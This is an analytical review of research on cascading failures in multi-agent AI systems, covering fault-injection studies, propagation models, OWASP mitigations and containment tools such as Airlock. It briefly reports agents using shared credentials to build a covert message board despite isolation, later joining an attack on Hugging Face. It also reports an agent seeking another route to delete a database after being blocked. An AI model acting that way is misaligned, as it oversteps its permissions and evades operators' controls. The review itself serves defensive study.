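| Injected fault | MetaGPT (linear) | Table-Critic (iterative) |
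|---|---|---|
| A plan that cannot work | As low as 44% | Above 89% |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent completely | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

The last row is the closest to planner-executor coupling. In Table-Critic, the researchers told the judge to accept the first agent's answers without verification, then put errors into those answers. GPT-5 mostly followed the instruction, so the errors passed through. DeepSeek-V3 often questioned the answers despite the instruction. Newer models have overtaken both, so the exact gap may not last, but the result suggests that following instructions more closely can make a system more fragile when the instruction is bad.

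Jia and colleagues conclude that iterative designs neutralise over 40 per cent of the faults that cause collapse in linear ones. That seems too strong. The figure appears to come from the gap of about 45 percentage points for unworkable plans, but one system was writing code and the other was answering questions about tables, which may explain some of the gap. The results support the narrower conclusion that a working review loop can catch errors that a fixed sequence would pass on.

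### Measuring spread between agents

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison by running the same 100 tasks, from five domains, through three arrangements of agents. With three model configurations, the study covers more than 29,000 runs. They disrupted messages when an agent requested an action, when a result came back, and when an agent handed evidence to another that would verify it or make a decision, then traced the effects downstream.

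This is the most direct measurement of spread discussed so far. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 89.4 per cent had a recorded effect later in the workflow, and 80.2 per cent ended in a failed task. The agents still completed the task in 1,457 runs, or about one in ten of those with a later effect.

In the same study, 20.7 per cent of the 8,335 failures with complete records were silent, meaning they gave no immediate signal. The share rose to 76.2 per cent when part of a message's content was missing and the rest was still readable. This supports OWASP's concern about steps that look valid, but mainly for that kind of fault. Most of the failures produced some signal that an operator could have used.

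Agents in a flat arrangement completed 53.0 per cent of tasks despite the faults, compared with 3.3 per cent in a sequential arrangement and 3.2 per cent in a hierarchy. The flat arrangement did better by about 66 percentage points when the message handing over evidence was lost, but the difference was less than one point when the fault occurred at either of the other two places. Changing to the flat arrangement rescued between 19.3 and 27.0 per cent of failed runs, while changing the language model rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

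Zhou and colleagues found that the flat arrangement helped mainly when the necessary evidence could still reach later agents by an unaffected path, so flat systems are not always safer. If the planner in the refund case saved the false approval where every agent could read it, each extra path would deliver the same false statement. The experiment disrupted communication but not the models' own reasoning, so its results apply less to hallucinations than to lost or damaged messages.

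There is also some evidence against the general claim that language models make connected systems more fragile. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of agents for Byzantine fault tolerance, the ability to reach a sound result even when some members send false or contradictory information. Groups based on language models were more reliable than groups of traditional agents across various network layouts. A language model can sometimes recognise that a message makes no sense, as DeepSeek-V3 did in Table-Critic, so it can stop a fault as well as spread it.

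### What developers' bug reports show

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied faults that developers had already found and fixed. They collected 13,602 issues and code changes from 40 open-source projects and examined a sample of 385 by hand. The causes were often mundane, such as mismatched data formats (101 faults) and changes in other software that the projects depended on (79). Another 29 came from poor error handling, where a program hid the original failure or lost the information needed to explain it.

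Shah and colleagues describe "propagation" from faults to symptoms and root causes, but their analysis doesn't follow a fault from one agent to another. They labeled each fault by type, symptom and cause, then used a standard data-mining method to find labels that often occur together. For example, 26 of the 28 installation errors occurred with a change in a dependency. They interpret these links as co-occurrence, not causation.

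The sample also favours faults that leave a clear trace in a bug report. Only 37 of the 385 faults came from applications, while 234 came from the frameworks that developers use to build them. When the team surveyed 145 practitioners, several said that the categories needed more on coordination between agents, including misread messages, circular tasks and prompt injections that cascade. One wrote that coordination caused bigger problems than the failure of individual tools. These comments are weak evidence of how often such problems occur, but they suggest that the problem OWASP describes is familiar to people who build these systems.

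### Failed tasks and system-wide harm

The experiments provide good evidence that a fault in one agent can ruin the work of others. Neither study shows system-wide harm, such as one fault spreading to a growing number of customers, companies or unrelated systems. In MAS-FIRE, a failure is a program that doesn't work, a wrong answer about a table or an unfinished task in a simulated shop, and the damage ends with the task. Zhou and colleagues follow the effects further along the workflow, but they too judge the final outcome task by task.

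A task success rate can be misleading about harm. If the executor refuses to issue the 4,000 refunds, the task counts as a failure even though the shop keeps its money, whereas every payment succeeds if it issues them all. An experiment on ASI08 would need to count the agents and actions that one fault affects, estimate the cost of the damage, and run long enough to show whether the total keeps growing.

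There appears to be no published method behind the frequently repeated claim that one compromised agent poisoned 87 per cent of downstream decisions within four hours. Without one, a reader can't know how many agents took part, how they were connected, whether any of them checked their inputs, or what counted as a poisoned decision. The four-hour period is also hard to interpret, because some agents act every second and others once a day. An organisation that wants to estimate its own exposure should disregard the figure and inject faults into a test copy of its system.

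## The ten mitigations and how well they contain a fault

The published entry gives ten guidelines for preventing and limiting cascades. Will Velida quotes all ten in *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents* and explains how far he got in applying them to Biotrackr, a side project with a chat agent that answers questions about health data. His account shows which guidelines a developer working alone can implement, but Biotrackr has only one agent, so it can't show whether they stop a fault from passing between agents.

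| Guideline | The link it breaks | Main cost | In Velida's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-tolerant design | A failed model, tool or data source brings down whatever relies on it | Fallbacks to build, and weaker answers while they run | Built |
| Isolation and trust boundaries | A faulty agent reaches systems outside its job | Agents can do less | Built |
| Short-lived credentials for each task, with a rule check on high-impact calls | An agent uses leftover access to act on a bad plan | Credentials to issue and rules to write | Partly: short-lived tokens, but not one per task |
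| Independent policy engine | The executor carries out a bad plan | Rules to maintain, and some delay | Partly: fixed tools and instructions, no engine |
| Output validation and human gates | A false output reaches the next agent | Tokens, time and reviewers' attention | Mostly left out |
| Rate limits and monitoring | Actions spread faster than anyone can respond | False alarms, and delays to genuine bursts of work | Partly: limits, but no automatic alerts |
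| Quotas, progress caps and circuit breakers | One plan sets off an unlimited number of actions | Interruptions to legitimate work | Partly: a breaker, but no quota per conversation |
| Drift detection | Behaviour or oversight worsens slowly and nobody notices | Baselines to set and revise | Left out, though he records the data |
| Replay in an isolated copy | A looser policy goes live with an untested weakness | A second environment | Left out |
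| Tamper-evident logs | Operators can't trace the damage, so they undo only part of it | Storage and a little delay | Partly: logs, but not tamper-evident |

Velida found it easiest to add five standard protections, including time limits, controlled retries and a circuit breaker, which took a single line of code. He skipped replay because of the expense. He considers a policy engine unnecessary for a single user but critical once agents can call other agents. The parts he built mostly come from ordinary web engineering, while several of the missing ones address the harder part of ASI08, output that looks fine but is wrong.

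### Limiting what a fault can reach

Fault-tolerant design assumes that the model, the tools and outside sources will all fail at some point. Velida's tools return a short error message when a service is down, and they can reuse stored results for up to an hour. AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP01 Design modular, fault-tolerant agentic reasoning components* recommends splitting an agent's reasoning into stages, each with a fallback that starts when error rates climb. These measures help when a component stops working, but a planner that falsely reports an approval is still working, so no fallback starts. Reusing stored results could even keep the false report in use.

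Isolation can contain a fault even if no one recognises it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives a precise version for agents that delegate. Each resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage an agent could do with it, and each agent has a damage budget. When an agent delegates a task, the recipient gets no permission that the delegating agent lacks and no larger budget. By induction, the last agent in a chain can damage only what the first could have damaged. The theorem covers one chain at a time, so executors working in parallel would also need to share a budget.

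A fault can still do a lot of harm within those limits. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) point out in *Airlock* that a bad output can pass between agents without any of them exceeding its permissions. The refund executor, for example, is permitted to pay refunds. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) likewise warns that securing one interface doesn't make the whole system safe.

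Shared access can also undo the isolation between agents. Zhan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used shared credentials for a package repository to build a message board during cybersecurity tests that were meant to keep them apart. Monitoring flagged the activity, but nobody understood its significance and the run continued. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, new agents had built another board, where roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows why OWASP wants credentials to be narrow and temporary, although it is closer to ASI10 (rogue agents) than to a spreading error. Read-only access to the repository would probably have made the board much harder to build.

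Isolation makes an agent less useful. Anthropic runs the code Claude writes in its chat product inside a container that lasts one session. The company describes the blast radius as minimal but notes that Claude has no lasting workspace there and no access to the user's files. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sensibly recommends the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its job.

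### A simple model of spread

A small model helps to compare the other controls. It is an illustration and does not come from OWASP. Suppose each bad output triggers *k* new tasks, and a share *p* of those tasks takes in the fault and passes it on. The average number of newly affected tasks per bad output is then:

R = k × p

With *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.3, R is 1.5. One bad output affects 1.5 tasks on average, those affect 2.25, and after ten rounds the total is about 171. Now add a check that catches half of the bad outputs before they pass on. This halves *p*, so R falls to 0.75 and the fault dies out. The expected total, counting the first task, is:

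1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4

Even a mediocre check can therefore make a large difference, because catching just over a third of bad outputs brings R below 1 in this example. Cutting fan-out from five tasks per output to three also works, giving an R of 0.9 and an expected total of 10. These are averages, so an individual cascade can be much larger. The model also doesn't account for differences in harm between tasks, such as refunding a kettle and shutting down a warehouse.

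Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, derived a fuller version, in which a false claim starts to spread when β × ρ(A) > δ. Here β is the chance that one agent's output makes another adopt the claim, ρ(A) measures how strongly the network of agents feeds back into itself, and δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim. When they fitted the model to real runs, δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped a false claim once they had adopted it.

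Xie and colleagues call their threshold a heuristic, and it can miss errors that spread in only one direction. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero, so the formula predicts no growth, yet they observed errors passing from one agent to the next along chains.

### Checks that share the agent's mistakes

A policy engine is a separate program that compares each proposed action with written rules. The shop could have a rule that any batch of refunds above £5,000 needs a matching entry in the finance department's ledger. Such a check takes little computing. *ESAA* (2026), which describes a system that stops coding agents from writing changes directly, estimates that checking each message's format adds 200 to 500 tokens per call and less than a second of delay. That estimate doesn't cover rules like the one about the ledger, and a false approval can be correctly formatted. The ledger rule can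 help only if somebody thought to write it beforehand.

Output validation has to judge the content itself, often with a language model, and the simple model can overstate how well this works. That model gives each check an independent 50 per cent chance of catching the fault. But suppose the checker uses the same language model as the planner, and both always accept the same half of all false claims. The checker still catches half of the faults on average, but it misses the other half every time. For those faults, R stays at 1.5 and they keep growing.

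Adding checkers of the same kind doesn't help. Two independent checks that each miss half the errors would let a quarter through, which gives an R of 0.375 and an expected total of 1.6 tasks. If the two checks have identical blind spots, R stays at 1.5 for the claims they both miss. The September draft recommended "four-eyes approval" by a second agent for critical decisions, but its value depends almost entirely on how much the second agent differs from the first.

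Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice in six common agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent adopted it, even in setups with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. They also tested self-review, where an agent checks its own message before sending it. When the researchers disguised a false claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, self-review kept the claim out of the final result in at most 19 per cent of runs, and in one framework in under 1 per cent.

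A checker can also fail because it has the same input as the agent it checks. *OrchestraBench* (2026) tested a language model that routed work between stages and could correct errors. In a seven-stage pipeline, this router cut the spread of hidden faults by a factor of about 5.5. But it had received the correct value from the earlier stage, and *OrchestraBench* attributes most of the benefit to that trusted value, not to the model's ability to spot errors. At the shop, the finance ledger would supply the trusted value.

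Xie and colleagues had more success with a layer that intercepts every message and splits it into individual claims. It releases claims that match confirmed facts, sends back those that contradict them, and either verifies the rest or labels them as uncertain. Depending on the setting, this kept 89 to 94 per cent of runs clean. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per usable result, compared with 12,700 for self-review, and took 218 seconds instead of 92. The researchers built the knowledge base used for verification themselves, so a company with less complete records should expect weaker results.

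Clean results alone are a poor measure of a defence, because a defence can contain a fault by breaking the workflow. AGrail, a rival method in the same study, often did this. It kept 79 per cent of runs free of the false claim, but only 11 per cent produced a result that was both clean and usable.

### The dispute over human review

A person is usually the most independent checker, and OWASP recommends human review of high-risk outputs. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that such review works for long. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says people who must repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He compares them to emergency-room nurses, who respond to every alarm on their first day but eventually miss a real emergency after weeks of false alarms.

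Brandwine relies on experience rather than measurements, but a simple calculation supports him. Docker's *17,600 Actions* (2026) assumes thirty seconds to review each attacker action that Hugging Face reconstructed from the July incident. Reviewing them all would take 147 hours, while the attack lasted four and a half days (108 hours). At the same rate, a reviewer would need 33 hours to check the shop's 4,000 refunds.

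I read OWASP's advice as calling for few gates, reserved for high-impact actions, since it asks for human review only where the risk is high. The shop needs one approval for the £160,000 batch, and a reviewer who sees one such request a month can spend ten minutes calling finance. The shop must decide in advance what counts as high impact and apply the threshold to running totals. Otherwise a planner could send 4,000 separate £40 requests and never reach the gate.

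Amazon's alternative keeps a named person responsible for what an agent does. Each agent has its own identity, so the logs show that it acted on that person's behalf. Amazon also sets fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions for each task. Most of this matches OWASP's guidelines on isolation, credentials and policy enforcement, so the two sides disagree less than the headline suggests. Accountability gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but it can't stop a payment already under way.

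Brandwine also recommends that policy engines give agents a reason when they block an action. When Amazon's controls simply refused to let an agent delete a database, the agent looked for another way to achieve the same result. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt live services gave much better results.

### Why an ordinary circuit breaker misses a plausible error

A circuit breaker cuts off calls automatically once failures pass a set limit. Velida's breaker opens when 10 per cent of calls fail within 30 seconds. In his hypothetical example, an overloaded database starts refusing requests. Without controls, the agent makes about 50 tool calls and sends the whole conversation to the language model each time, which he estimates would cost about $2. With controlled retries and a breaker, he estimates a cost of about $0.01, because the agent tries three times, gives up and tells the user.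 The gap depends on how freely the agent would otherwise retry, but the saving is believable and grows with the number of users.

The refund case would not trip this breaker, because all 4,000 payments succeed and the error rate stays at zero. Agentic Notes Library, an online collection of engineering notes, calls a breaker tuned for unreliable services "useless against a semantic hallucination that passes all schema checks". A rate limit would help somewhat. At the 100 calls a minute that Velida's gateway allows, the refunds would take 40 minutes. That gives somebody time to notice, but no call would break the limit. In the trading scenario, a single oversized purchase would raise neither the error rate nor the call rate.

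OWASP places its circuit breakers between the planner and the executor, where they could respond to other quantities, such as the total value of a plan or the number of customers it affects. Henderson and Nagpal's draft went further and described breakers as checkpoints that test the meaning of each output. A breaker that trips at £5,000 of refunds would have stopped the refunds made under the false approval after 125 payments. It would also hold up refunds for a genuine product recall until somebody released them.

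Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit shows how much a circuit breaker's usefulness can depend on its trigger. Microsoft (2026) launched the toolkit in April as the first to address all ten of OWASP's agentic risks. Microsoft's *OWASP Agentic Security Initiative (ASI 2026)*, an internal self-assessment, rates its coverage of ASI08 as full. The rating is based on a breaker that opens after a set number of consecutive failures and a cap on tool calls per minute. The breaker would not open in the refund case, because the count of consecutive failures would stay at zero. Moreover, the evidence listed for the breaker is a code-review rule called "missing-circuit-breaker", which warns developers that a breaker is missing but doesn't supply one.

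The toolkit has other features that would help, including identity checks between agents and a monitor that quarantines agents with unusual activity, but it has no built-in workflow for human approval. A fairer rating for ASI08 would be "Partial", which the same document gives to three other risks.

Monitoring contains a fault only if somebody or something acts on the alarm. When Xie and colleagues tested their message layer with detection switched on and blocking switched off, only 3.1 per cent of runs stayed clean, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. OWASP does recommend that systems throttle or pause when they detect an anomaly, and this matters more than the dashboards.

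### Drift, replay and logs

Drift detection is meant for slow cascades. Velida records how many tools his agent calls in each turn, normally one to three, but he has set no baseline or alert, so a gradual rise could go unnoticed. These counts are easy to collect but are weak evidence of whether the agent's decisions are right. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* suggests watching for more approvals and fewer checks over time, which seems more useful because it measures the safeguards directly.

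OWASP recommends replaying the last week's recorded actions in an isolated copy of the system before loosening any policy. The change goes ahead only if the damage in the replay stays within preset caps. If the shop wanted to raise the planner's refund limit, it would first replay last week's plans under the new limit.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) shows one way to put a number on the damage. Its system, GuardedAct, simulates a proposed repair and estimates the blast radius as:

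B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service within three steps of the one under repair. The weight w(s) is the service's share of traffic, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that action *a* degrades it. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses become more than 50 per cent slower or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. Mass refunds would score close to zero on this measure, so the shop would need to measure money instead.

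Replay also tests only what happened last week. If no agent invented an approval in that time, the new policy will pass. The September draft recommended fault injection, which would fill this gap, but the ten guidelines that Velida quotes don't include it. A team can easily add fault injection to replay by inserting a false approval into the recorded week.

Logs address the older threat T8, untraceable actions, though they don't prevent the first bad action. OWASP asks for records of messages, decisions and outcomes that nobody can alter without detection, with a trail showing what led to each action. Velida's logs show which tools the agent called and when, but not which result influenced which answer. Storage is rarely an obstacle. *ESAA* reports about 15 kilobytes for a log of 86 events.

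### Stopping a fault that has already spread

A good enough record can also help while the cascade is still running. Zhan and colleagues' Airlock system records which agent read which output. When an alert flags a bad output, Airlock follows the record forward to every task that used that output. It can then pause all those tasks, or calculate the least disruptive set of blocks that keeps them from taking harmful actions.

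The researchers compared this with the standard controls in A2A, Google's software for connecting agents. They used scripted workers instead of language models, so they knew exactly which outputs were bad:

| Response to the alert | Runs with no further harm | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Airlock: pause every affected task | 42 of 42 | 83% |
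| Airlock: block selected actions | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Rolling the workflow back to an earlier state, an option in the LangGraph framework, prevented further harm in all 18 runs but repeated 25 external actions. Repeating an action could make the shop pay the same refund twice.

Zhan and colleagues then tested Airlock with language models that prepared real meeting rooms from a shared calendar. They corrupted one booking, and the model that read it accepted the error in every run, across six sets of models, including frontier models. After the alert, no wrong lamp command or announcement got through. Pausing every affected task left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while with selective blocking the models still answered five correctly.

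This is the strongest containment result so far, but it depends on an alert. In the main comparisons, the researchers supplied that alert themselves, using their knowledge of what was false. Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in a separate test, but those faults were agents exceeding their permissions or time limits, which the refund executor never does.

Airlock doesn't repair memory either. In a smart-home test where the alert came late, the assistant had already stored a bad schedule and got all 45 answers wrong. The September draft recommended keeping versions of an agent's memory so that operators could restore a clean one, but the ten guidelines as Velida quotes them also omit that advice. Airlock also has trouble at scale. In a stress test with 63 agents, the records reached its coordinator up to 91 seconds late, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.
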